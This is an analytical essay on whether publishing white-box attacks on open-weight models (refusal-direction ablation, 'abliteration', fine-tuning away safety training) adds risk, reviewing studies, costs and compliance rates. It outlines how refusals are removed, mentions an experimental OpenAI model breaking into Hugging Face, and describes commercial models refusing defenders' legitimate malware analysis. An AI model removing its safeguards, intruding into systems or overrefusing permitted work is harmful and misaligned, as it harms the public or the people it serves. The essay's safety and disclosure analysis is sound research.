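# Do White-Box Attacks Reveal or Create the Fragility of Open-Weight Safety?

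## Open weights, refusal training and white-box access

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1. Developers usually train these models to refuse harmful requests before releasing them, but people who download the models can undo that training. In June 2024, researchers showed that a single pattern of internal activity largely governs whether a chat model refuses, and that suppressing the pattern stops most refusals. They argued that publishing this added little risk because people could already remove the protection cheaply. Whether such research only exposes an existing weakness or also makes harm more likely depends partly on how models learn to refuse and on who can access the parts of the model that control refusal.

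### From base model to chat model

A language model is a neural network, made up of a very large number of simple processing units that are arranged in layers and pass numbers to one another. The weights are the strengths of the connections between those units. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, compares weights to knobs and dials in a machine. A model has billions of weights, and no engineer sets them by hand. The file that stores them contains no written rule about explosives or malware.

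Training sets a model's weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the network predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the predictions are wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field guided by more than 100 experts, describes runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The result of pre-training is a base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions or to refuse requests.

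A base model continues an instruction like any other text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, shows a small Mistral base model continuing an instruction that the chat version would carry out. Base models also reproduce whatever patterns were in their training data, including misinformation and abuse, and they have not been trained to decline requests.

Developers then train the model further. In supervised fine-tuning, they keep the same prediction task but use good examples of instructions paired with the responses they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which comes next, people say which of several answers they prefer, and a separate network learns to predict those preferences. Developers use its scores to steer the model towards answers that people would rate highly. Safety training is the part of this further training that teaches a model to refuse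 harmful requests. According to the NPR report, some harmful requests still get through, and users complain that chatbots refuse innocent ones.

It is tempting to picture the result as a neutral engine with a thin layer of censorship on top. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists that picture among its six. Fine-tuning and human feedback change the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so there is no separate safety component to unscrew. (Filters that scan a model's inputs and outputs are separate software. DeepSeek-R1 has both kinds of restriction, some of it in the weights and some in filters around the deployed service.)

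Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training and that removing it afterwards is hard. So a chat model that refuses to explain something may well still have the knowledge to do so. Safety training has changed how the model responds to the request, but has probably had much less effect on what it could say. Otherwise, an attacker would gain very little by removing refusals.

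### Who keeps control after release

Closed models, such as Claude and GPT-6.2 Astra, are available only through their developers' services. The user sends text to the company's computers and receives text back, but never gets access to the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* orders the levels of access from most closed to most open: models nobody outside can use, models inside a single app, models that other software can call, models that customers can fine-tune through the developer's service, and models with downloadable weights, with or without the training code and data.

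Downloadable models are often loosely called "open source." Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term for releases that include training data and code as well as weights, such as the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2. Few developers release all three. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data required by the standard definition of open source. The distinction matters less for the safety question than it might seem, since the weights alone are enough to run and modify a model.

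To stop misuse, the developer of a closed model can check who its customers are, watch for suspicious patterns of use, filter inputs and outputs, and close accounts. It can also reverse an update. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which outside evaluators found to be excessively flattering and to encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for every user of the service. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released later that year, which had more than 3 million downloads a month according to Casper and colleagues. A hosting site can take a file down, which will stop many casual users, but copies on private machines keep working.

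Filters are no more effective, because anyone who downloads the model can choose not to run a filter published with it. The only protection that comes with the weights themselves is what training has put into them, and whoever has the weights can change that too. The developer will not know, because the model runs on someone else's computer and needs no internet connection.

The same freedom has legitimate uses, some of them urgent. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall describes how an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face first asked commercial American models to help investigate, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model. Refusals can block defenders as well as attackers, because a defender's request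 to examine an attack can look much like a request from the attacker.

### Prompts, retraining and internal edits

Someone who wants an answer that a model has learned to refuse can go about it in roughly three ways.

The most familiar way to get past a model's refusals is to reword the request, which is called jailbreaking. The NPR report mentions harmful requests written as poems. Jailbreaking requires only the ability to send the model text, so it can be used on closed models as well as open ones, and it often works. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, testers at FAR.AI, a nonprofit, got past the safeguards of two closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google and Grok 4.5 from xAI, with hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, prompts that work across many kinds of harmful request. But a jailbreak doesn't change the weights, so the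 refusals are back in place in the next conversation, and the developer of a closed model can patch the vulnerability once it learns of it.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a small set of examples. Hospitals and law firms do this for ordinary reasons, but it can also remove a model's refusals. Casper and colleagues cite research in which even harmless examples weakened a model's safety training, so the damage can be accidental. They also hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that protections can at most make this laborious. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, and researchers have used such services to weaken safeguards, but the developer can inspect the training data and decline the job.

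The remaining way is to find what the model's refusals depend on internally and interfere with that directly. This is a white-box attack, meaning one that uses access to a model's parameters or internal activity, whereas someone writing a jailbreak needs to see only the model's replies. Retraining a downloaded model is, strictly, a white-box attack too, but anyone can fine-tune a model without knowing how it refuses. An internal edit relies on a discovery about the refusal mechanism, which somebody has to make and, usually, publish. This is why the dispute about publication concerns interpretability, the branch of research that studies what goes on inside neural networks.

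### The refusal direction

The dispute centres on a discovery reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). While a model processes a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which is the model's internal activity at that point. One can treat this list as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular pattern across the numbers, which can be present strongly, weakly or not at all.

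Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found one direction that affected refusals. When they suppressed it, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they strengthened it, the model began refusing harmless ones. The second result is important because suppression alone might have stopped refusals by damaging something more general in the model. Since strengthening the direction also produces refusals, it looks much more like the thing that controls them. The range of model sizes also makes it less likely that the result is an accident of one company's training.

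This is compatible with the point that safety training has no detachable layer, because training can adjust weights throughout a network and still make the choice to answer or decline depend on one narrow signal. As far as the published work shows, nobody designed these models that way, which made the finding both surprising and usable.

A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), compared 11 sets of prompts that a model might decline, ranging from requests for help with crime to questions too vague to answer. In the model it examined most closely, each set had its own direction. On a scale where 1 means two directions are the same and 0 means they are unrelated, typical pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet strengthening any of the 11 had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, and the differences showed up mainly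 in how it refused. Removing the safety direction had a more selective effect. Safety refusals collapsed, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of the requests that were vague, incomplete or beyond its abilities. A single direction is therefore too simple a description of refusal in general, though it describes the refusals that safety training is meant to produce rather well.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two results from 2025. One found families of directions that can each control refusal. The other found that recognising harm is separate from refusing, and that the internal signal marking a request as harmful can persist when a jailbreak suppresses the refusal. A model that answers a dangerous question may therefore still represent the difference between dangerous and harmless questions, even though this no longer leads it to refuse.

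The way a developer trains refusal also matters. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) applied three training methods to three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. They found that training on written reasoning about why a request is or is not safe produced a distinct kind of internal computation in all three models. So the pattern of 2024 is not inevitable, and other training might make refusal harder to switch off. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem caution against treating any current method as a complete defence.

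Researchers can suppress the refusal direction temporarily while a model runs, which is enough for an experiment. Outside the laboratory, people have preferred to make the change permanent by editing the weights. This is popularly called abliteration, a play on "ablation", the researchers' word for removing a component to see what it did. An abliterated model is an ordinary model file that needs no special software, and whoever downloads it need not know how the edit works or that it came from a research paper. Such files are one kind of uncensored model, a modified copy of an open-weight model with its refusals removed, and people now share thousands of them.

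### A weakness and the people who use it

In the literal sense, white-box attacks reveal fragility that already exists. The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in 13 models came from the developers' own training and was present when each model was released. Fine-tuning could remove refusals without anyone knowing that the direction existed. In many cases the developer had also published the base model, which had never learned to refuse.

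A weakness causes harm only when somebody exploits it, and publishing an attack may lead more people to exploit a weakness that already existed. The dispute is about marginal risk, the expected harm with a publication minus the expected harm without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the same idea to the release of models and warns that a series of small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one.

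Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people would have removed a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, and that 1,000 people do so after an easier method is published. The model is as fragile as before. Publication has added risk if the other 900 include people who mean harm and would have been put off by the trouble of fine-tuning. It has added very little if the newcomers are mostly hobbyists, or if anyone determined enough to do damage was already among the first 100. Publication could also reduce risk overall, since a published weakness may lead developers to build better protection sooner.

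## The argument that publishing the attack added no new risk

When the researchers who found the refusal direction previewed their work online in April 2024, they wrote that they did not view disclosing their method as "introducing new risk." They noted that other teams had already shown that fine-tuning could cheaply undo safety training, and that the base version of every chat model in their study was also public. They acknowledged that their own method was even simpler and cheaper.

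The paper followed in June, and the revised version of October 2024 has a more guarded ethics statement. In it, Arditi and colleagues concede that the method "marginally lowers the bar" for removing refusals from open models. They put the cost at less than $5 of computing for a model with 70 billion parameters, and they call the method simpler than fine-tuning. But they believe that it does not "substantially alter the risk profile" of releasing such models. (Neel Nanda, the project's primary supervisor, later admitted to having underestimated the paper's importance.)

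This small change in wording changes what the researchers have to show. They could deny any new risk by pointing to what was already possible, but to say the added risk is not substantial, they need at least a rough estimate of how many more people can carry out the attack now that it is easier. The ethics statement gives a price but no such estimate.

The argument also relies on the limits of 2024 models. Arditi and colleagues suggest that the risk of misuse may have been relatively low then, but warn that it could become significant "in the near future." This part of the argument weakens as models improve.

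### What the argument takes for granted

The argument is mainly that people could already remove refusals, that doing so was cheap, and that everyone in the field knew it. The first claim is well established, since Arditi and colleagues cite three teams that had removed refusals by fine-tuning in 2023.

How easily attackers could already fine-tune a model is harder to judge, because computing time is only part of what they needed. Fine-tuning may be easy for someone who has done it before but out of reach for someone who has never trained a model. It also required harmful requests paired with compliant answers, which somebody had to write or find. The new method needed no such answers. Researchers widely knew that fine-tuning could undo safety training, but a person can know this without being able to do it.

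The point about base models, which the paper's ethics statement leaves out, is weaker than it looks. A base model does not refuse requests, but it only continues text, so it is a poor substitute for an assistant that does what the user asks. Somebody could train it to follow instructions, but that requires skill in fine-tuning, and the scarcity of that skill is in question. The point also holds only if the developer releases the base model. This was true of the models in the 2024 study, but a developer can release only the chat model.

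The argument also needs the premise that one motivated person can do the work for everyone, which neither statement spells out. If somebody skilled removes a model's refusals and uploads the result, everybody else only needs to download it, so it makes no difference whether 20 people or 20,000 could have done the work. This premise would connect the claim that somebody could already remove the refusals to the conclusion that nobody gains much from an easier way.

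The premise can also support the opposite conclusion. If one person can supply an uncensored copy to everyone, then a method that brings in one more willing person can open up a model that nobody had bothered with before. So the premise favours publication only for models that already had uncensored copies, or would soon have had them anyway. The ethics statements do not address how many models fit that description.

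### Who learns what

Saying that an attack "reveals" fragility can mean that it demonstrates a fact about the weights, warns people who could fix the problem, or shows others how to exploit it. A single paper can do all three, but each claim requires different evidence.

The easiest fact to establish is that the weights were fragile before anyone measured it. Arditi and colleagues ran edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test, and used the test's own classifier to count how often the models complied. The three Qwen models complied with 78 to 84 percent of the requests, compared with less than 10 percent before the edit. Three edited Llama 2 models complied with only 4 to 23 percent when they ran with their developer's default safety instructions, and with 61 to 80 percent without them. The degree of fragility therefore varied with the model and the conditions.

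It is less clear whether defenders learned something. The case for publication partly undermines itself here, because if everyone already knew that safety training was fragile, one more warning was worth little. In the April preview, the researchers modestly described their result as an additional data point on that fragility. But defenders could not have known beforehand how much of a model's refusal behaviour depended on one direction. That detail is potentially useful to a developer who wants to train refusal differently, but it also makes the attack easy.

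Attackers need only care whether they can now do something they could not do before, whatever the mechanism. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether a would-be attacker would have obtained the knowledge without the publication, and whether that person can use it once it is public. Publication adds little for top experts, who could have found the knowledge themselves, or for people with no relevant skill, who can't apply it. It matters most to those in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone" of capability.

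Who a publication helps depends on what the researchers release. A scientific insight mainly helps people who were nearly skilled enough to reach it themselves. Working code helps people with less skill, since experts could have written it from the paper. Arditi and colleagues released both their findings and their code, so they reached both groups. Their ethics statement does not discuss the option of publishing the findings alone. Withholding the code might not have made much difference for long, because a paper without code often prompts others to make its findings easy to use, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out.

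### The comparison with software flaws

In computer security, someone who discovers a flaw in a program usually tells the maker, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. AI researchers borrowed the idea in 2019, when OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure."

Shevlane and Dafoe describe how critics of that delay also drew on computer security to argue for openness. A team at the University of Washington had built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study the threat. The team reasoned that malicious actors would easily build their own version and that defenders needed to understand the attack. Two master's students at Brown University published a replica of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. The argument about the refusal direction five years later is much the same: malicious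 actors can carry out the attack anyway, and defenders need to know about it.

This argument is often right for ordinary software. Once a flaw is disclosed, a programmer can usually write a patch within weeks that removes it completely. Automatic updates then deliver the patch to users, and a fix to a website takes effect at once. Software flaws are also generally easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make, so attackers have a fair chance of finding a flaw without help, and keeping it secret gives users little protection.

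In other fields, publishing a flaw can make it widely known without making a fix available. In 2003 the security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Blaze said there was no simple or completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Owners would have had to replace their locks building by building, and locksmiths accused Blaze of irresponsibility.

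Released weights are more like the locks, because nobody can make sure that every copy receives safety updates, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes. In one respect, they are harder to fix than locks. A building's owner wants the better lock, just as a computer's owner usually wants the security patch, because the owner is the likely victim. But the person who would have to install a safer version of a downloaded model may want the unsafe one.

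Disclosure can still protect future models. A developer who reads about the refusal direction can try to train the next model so that its refusals are harder to remove, and many users will move to the newer model. The benefit depends on whether such training is possible and how long the older models remain good enough to be worth misusing.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and that this happens more often than in computer security. Their examples were synthetic voices and machine-written text, which exploit ordinary human habits such as trusting a familiar voice. Refusal training, by contrast, is a technical system that engineers can redesign, so Shevlane and Dafoe's pessimism may not fully apply to it. They also leave out the benefits of publishing other than security, such as scientific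 progress, so their argument is not a complete case for secrecy.

### More harm than what?

The standard definition of marginal risk comes from a debate about releasing models, not about publishing attacks on them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the extent to which open models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond what closed models or existing technologies, such as web search, already pose. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described a "high-level consensus" that this was the right way to judge openness.

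The definition needs a baseline, and the answer can depend on which one is chosen. An open model without refusals adds a good deal of risk compared with a closed model whose developer monitors its users, but a new way to remove refusals adds much less if people can already fine-tune the open model. Arditi and colleagues use the second baseline, which is reasonable for a decision about one paper, since the models were already public and they could not recall them. For the same reason, their answer has little bearing on whether releasing the models was wise.

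Kapoor and colleagues also list what a proper assessment should contain. It should identify the threat, including the attackers and their resources, and describe the existing risk and the defences against it. It should then give evidence of the added risk, consider how easily society could defend against it, and state its assumptions. They applied this list to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They add that an incomplete study may still be correct, but is not enough by itself to show an increase in risk.

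By that standard, the 2024 ethics statement by Arditi and colleagues is also incomplete, although they argue for the opposite conclusion. They describe the existing risk from fine-tuning and admit uncertainty about future models, but they don't say which harms they have in mind or who would commit them. Their only evidence on what the method adds is its low price and simplicity, and both suggest that it adds something. Few authors would attempt a full assessment in two paragraphs, but a statement that short can't support a firm conclusion about the added risk, which nobody has measured.

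The fact that people could already cause a harm does not settle whether a new release adds risk, as one of the worked cases from Kapoor and colleagues shows. People had long used Photoshop to make fake sexual images of real people, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images of women by 2020. Kapoor and colleagues nonetheless judged in early 2024 that open image models added considerable risk. Users could fine-tune them to depict a specific person, and once somebody had shared such a model, people without expertise could use it far more easily than Photoshop. The harm increased because it had become easier to cause.

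They found little added risk at the time in their other case, automated search for software flaws. Attackers had used such tools for years, and defenders had better access to the systems they were protecting. So an existing route to harm can make a new one unimportant, but only if the people who would take the new route could have taken the old one.

### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how the premises interact. Suppose 1,000 people would like to misuse an open model. The old method lets 20 of them remove its refusals themselves, and the newly published method lets 200 do so. The share of models with an uncensored copy that anyone can download rises from 60 percent before publication to 95 percent afterwards.

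All 1,000 people have access to an uncensored copy of a model if one is available, but otherwise only those who can make one themselves do. If *c* is the share of models with an uncensored copy available and *s* is the number of people who can make one, the average number of people with access to an uncensored copy of a model is 1,000 × *c* + *s* × (1 − *c*).

| Situation | Share of models with copies | People able to do it themselves | Average number with access |
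|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 60% | 20 | 600 + 8 = 608 |
| Easier method, no extra copies | 60% | 200 | 600 + 80 = 680 |
| Extra copies, old method only | 95% | 20 | 950 + 1 = 951 |
| After publication | 95% | 200 | 950 + 10 = 960 |
| Copies of every model, before and after | 100% | 20 or 200 | 1,000 |

Average access rises from 608 people to 960. Nearly all of the increase comes from the extra copies, which alone would have raised it to 951. The tenfold increase in the number of skilled people alone would have raised it only to 680. If every model already had an uncensored copy, publication would change nothing. That is the situation implicit in the no-new-risk argument, and the argument is valid there. Whether it was sound in 2024 depends on how close the world was to that situation.

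All of these numbers would be hard to establish. The figure of 1,000 would need evidence of intent, from criminal cases or from the records of companies that catch people misusing their services. It matters less than the others for judging the proportional change, because doubling it along with the two skill figures would double every result and leave the proportional change the same.

Measuring the 20 and the 200 would require an experiment. Researchers could recruit people with a realistic spread of skills, give half of them the old method and half the new one, set the same limits on time and money, and count the successes. They would have to decide what "the new method" includes, because having a research paper is very different from having a finished tool.

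Measuring the 60 and the 95 percent would require counting the copies on hosting sites by date and checking that they comply with harmful requests and still work properly. Even a perfect count would show only what happened before and after publication, whereas marginal risk compares what happened with the publication to what would have happened without it. If hobbyists using fine-tuning would have brought coverage to 90 percent anyway, average access without the publication would have reached 902, and the publication would account for 58 more people instead of 352.

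The average also doesn't show which models have uncensored copies. Someone who wants help with a crime does not pick a model at random, and one good uncensored model may be enough. Covering the remaining 40 percent would add almost nothing if they were obscure models, but the average would understate the change if they included the most capable ones.

To estimate the harm from access, an analyst would also have to estimate how many of these people attempt to cause harm, how often they succeed only because of the model's help, and how much damage results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is limited to highly motivated malicious actors. An easier method reduces the skill needed but does not supply a motive, so its effect on harm depends on how many people already have the motive and lack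 only the skill.

### How papers published in 2026 justify disclosure

In 2024 the precedent of fine-tuning made the refusal-direction method seem harmless, and by 2026 that method had become a precedent too. *From Latents to Wires* (2026) describes another way to remove a chosen behaviour from a model, and one of the behaviours tested is a refusal. The researchers acknowledge in their ethics statement that someone could use the technique against safety training, but they argue that removing behaviours from open-weight models is "already practical" through fine-tuning and directional ablation, their term for suppressing a direction.

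Shevlane and Dafoe had objected to this form of reasoning in 2020. They argued that researchers deciding whether to publish should disregard two common defences of publication: that another group would soon publish the same thing, and that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature. Instead, they wrote, researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

The earlier example illustrates their concern. If five papers in a row each raised the number of capable people by a little under 60 percent, that number would grow from 20 to 200, even though each team could honestly call its contribution incremental.

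The argument is fair for a paper that adds nothing to what an attacker can do. Earlier papers are already public, so withholding the new one would protect nobody and deprive the field of a result. But Arditi and colleagues conceded that their paper added a little, and assessing such papers one at a time will always miss how much they add together.

Besides citing precedent, the ethics statement of *From Latents to Wires* points out that the researchers chose to remove a refusal about fictional writing involving consenting adults, not dangerous capabilities. This choice limits what the experiment itself produces but, as the statement accepts, not what others might use the technique for. The researchers also discuss a possible defence and measure how much harder it makes removing the refusal.

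The claim that removal attacks are "already public" is stronger in *Fool's Gold* (2026), because the paper proposes a defence and no new way to remove refusals. The defence is meant to ensure that if a model's safety training is removed, its answers to harmful requests will not work. But answers that do not work can still be dangerous. In an audit of 448 outputs reported in the ethics appendix, reviewers judged 6.9 percent of the defended model's answers potentially more hazardous, compared with 1.3 percent of accidentally flawed answers from an undefended model. The researchers do not distribute models without safety training, and they keep the generated text under access controls.

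Other statements make no claim about marginal risk and appeal to the benefits instead. In *WRDO*, Evseev, Solodkin and colleagues (2026) say that methods for suppressing refusal may increase harmful compliance, for example in cyber abuse and disinformation. They justify the work as a tool for safety evaluation and report that their method can also partly restore refusals to a model that has lost them. They mainly advise developers to add layers such as monitoring and external classifiers rather than rely on refusal alone. That is good advice for a company that runs a model as a service, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave those layers out.

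Kim, Park and Choi (2026) make a similar argument more briefly in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*. They acknowledge that malicious actors could misuse the findings, but argue that disclosure is necessary to anticipate and reduce failures in future models. This is almost the same as the argument from software security, except that disclosure is meant to improve future models instead of leading to a patch.

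The ethics paragraph of *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a study comparing newer open models with their predecessors, is about how the researchers handle harmful material. They identify their sets of harmful prompts only by name and size, and they keep the models' harmful answers private. This stops the paper from spreading those answers but has little effect on marginal risk, because anyone who can remove a model's refusals can generate answers of their own.

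## How cheaply safety training could be removed before interpretability

In April 2024, the claim that people could already remove refusals rested mainly on four papers from October and November 2023, all of which used fine-tuning.

### Four fine-tuning studies from 2023

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned the largest of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, the most capable open-weight model when it came out. They spent less than $200 on generating the training examples and renting a single GPU, the kind of chip that trains and runs AI models. Of 783 harmful requests in seven categories, such as hacking, Meta's version refused 744 and the fine-tuned version refused 5.

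These figures count refusals, and a model can stop refusing and still give a useless answer. Meta's own Llama 2 chat models were also already vulnerable to a simple jailbreak, which cut their refusal rate to between 35 and 55 percent on a different test.

The weakness extended beyond Meta's models. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight chat models from five organisations on 100 harmful examples, which took about an hour of GPU time. Meta had used about 100,000 examples to make one of these models safe, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. The test questions came from three categories of harm that the training examples left out, so the models had learned to comply in general, not just on the topics they were trained on. The change also carried over to other languages. After training in English only, the Llama 2 model gave prohibited answers to 98.5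 percent of the questions in Chinese and 92.5 percent in French.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, needed only ten examples to remove safety training by fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the smallest Llama 2 chat model and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune, and tested both on 330 requests for things that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted only answers that scored 5.

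In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service as part of a testing exercise with the company. They tried 59 prohibited requests on the fine-tuned model, as well as 16 harder ones. It answered 10 of the harder requests outright and the other six after further conversation.

| Model | Training examples | Reported effort | Harmful requests answered before | After |
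|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat, 70 billion parameters | Not published | Under $200, one GPU | 5% | 99.4% |
| Eight open chat models, 7 to 13 billion parameters | 100 | One GPU hour | 0 to 25.5% | 98 to 99.5% |
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion parameters | 10 | Five training steps | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion parameters | 100 | Not stated | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | 10 | Under $0.20 | 1.8% | 88.8% |
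| GPT-4 (closed) | 340 | Under $245 | 6.8% | 94.9% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because each team chose its own requests and its own criteria for a harmful answer. But they all show a change in the same direction, and it is far too large for differences in scoring to explain.

Training accounted for only about $63 of Zhan and colleagues' total cost, and they had to estimate that figure because OpenAI had no public price for fine-tuning GPT-4. Writing the harmful requests accounted for $135. The 20 cents for GPT-3.5 Turbo is what OpenAI charged for the training and leaves out the time the researchers spent choosing and checking examples. So computing was already a minor expense in 2023, and most of the remaining cost was human work.

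The models lost little general ability, though none of the tests measured skill at anything dangerous. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the large Llama 2 model went from 62 to 63 percent and GPT-4 from 82.0 to 81.3 percent. Yang and colleagues ran six tests on each of their models, and the averages changed by between −1.0 and +2.6 points. Some individual scores fell further. Falcon dropped from 27.2 to 20.8 on a reasoning test, and one of the Baichuan 2 models dropped from 74.1 to 67.8 on a test of common sense.

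Two of the six rows concern closed models, and they support the premise less well than the others. They show that OpenAI's safety training was as easy to undo as Meta's, but OpenAI could still add safeguards afterward, while Meta could not do so for Llama 2. After Zhan and colleagues reported their results, OpenAI began filtering some harmful prompts, although the researchers' training examples still got through when they wrote the paper.

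### Harmless examples can weaken refusals too

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of test requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered harmfully rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent, and the Llama 2 model's share rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent. The results with Dolly were slightly milder. A company that adapts a chat model to its own business could therefore weaken the model's refusals without noticing.

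In another experiment, they wrote ten conversations that contained nothing harmful but trained the model to put obedience first. The share of harmful answers rose from zero to as much as 87.3 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1 percent for Llama 2. Someone could therefore remove refusals on purpose without harmful training answers, although Arditi and colleagues later wrote that fine-tuning requires them.

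More recent work finds bigger accidental effects, under harsher conditions. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two newer chat models on 100 examples from Alpaca. The rate of harmful answers rose from 6.2 to 75.4 percent in Llama 3.1 and from 7.3 to 63.6 percent in Qwen2.5. The paper calls the loss of general ability mild. That is fair for Qwen2.5, whose MMLU score dropped by less than 5 points, but it understates the loss for Llama 3.1, whose score fell from 68.6 to 55.0 percent, enough for a hobbyist to notice.

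The result also depends heavily on the type of fine-tuning. Those figures come from adjusting all of a model's weights. When Guo and colleagues instead used LoRA, a cheaper technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, harmful answers stayed below 5 percent in both models after 100 examples. After 5,000 examples they reached 44.8 percent in Llama 3.1 but only 9.1 percent in Qwen2.5. So harmless fine-tuning can destroy a model's refusals, but LoRA often leaves most of them in place. It doesn't stop someone who means to remove them, since Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to do that.

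The loss of safety does not seem to come only from a few odd examples in the harmless data. Guo and colleagues picked the 100 Alpaca examples that should have interfered least with safety, and after training on them Llama 3.1 still gave harmful answers 52.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent for a random 100.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why training on something unrelated, such as maths problems, can affect refusals. The first adjustments hardly touch the combinations of weights that safety depends on, but each adjustment changes the slope that the next one follows, and the path gradually bends towards those combinations. If this is right, a developer can't guarantee safety just by checking that training starts in a harmless direction.

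### Why so little training is enough

Researchers had some evidence before April 2024 that safety training leaves most of a model's knowledge intact, although much of that evidence came from simple models.

Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained models on artificial tasks to see exactly what fine-tuning changed. Fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying abilities. Usually the model learned a small addition on top of them, which Jain and colleagues call a "wrapper", and this made an ability seem lost when it was still there. A few steps of further training on a related task brought the ability back.

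Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained a version of GPT-2 to avoid toxic language by showing it pairs of better and worse continuations, a common technique in safety training. Its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but its weights barely changed. Every part of the network scored above 0.99 for similarity to the same part before training, where 1 means identical. The components that promoted toxic words were still there, but the model had learned to avoid activating them. Lee and colleagues could make it toxic again by reactivating them. Avoiding toxic language is much simpler than refusing to help with a crime, and GPT-2 was small even then, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

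In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched two Llama 2 chat models for weights that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for general usefulness. These made up about 3 percent of the total. With them disabled, the models went from answering none of the harmful requests to answering more than 90 percent, with little loss of general ability.

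That paper appeared in February 2024, two months before the preview of the refusal direction, and it too removed refusals by studying a model's internals. Fine-tuning was therefore not the only method in use before then. The paper also suggests that protecting the right 3 percent of weights would not fix the problem. When Wei and colleagues froze those weights and fine-tuned the rest, the refusals survived only minor changes to the model. They suspect that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism.

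Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave the most concrete explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, published in June 2024, the same month as the full paper on the refusal direction. They argue that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, the words or pieces of words that a model writes one at a time. The smallest Llama 2 chat model began its response to 96.1 percent of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To see what safety training had changed, the team took a set of harmful answers and compared the probabilities that the chat model and its base model gave to the next token at each position. The probabilities differed greatly at the start of an answer and much less further on.

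They then made the base model, which had received no safety training, begin its answers with a refusal. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 percent to as little as 2.1 percent, because text that starts with a refusal normally continues as one. Conversely, when the researchers supplied enough of the opening of a harmful answer, the chat models continued it more than half the time.

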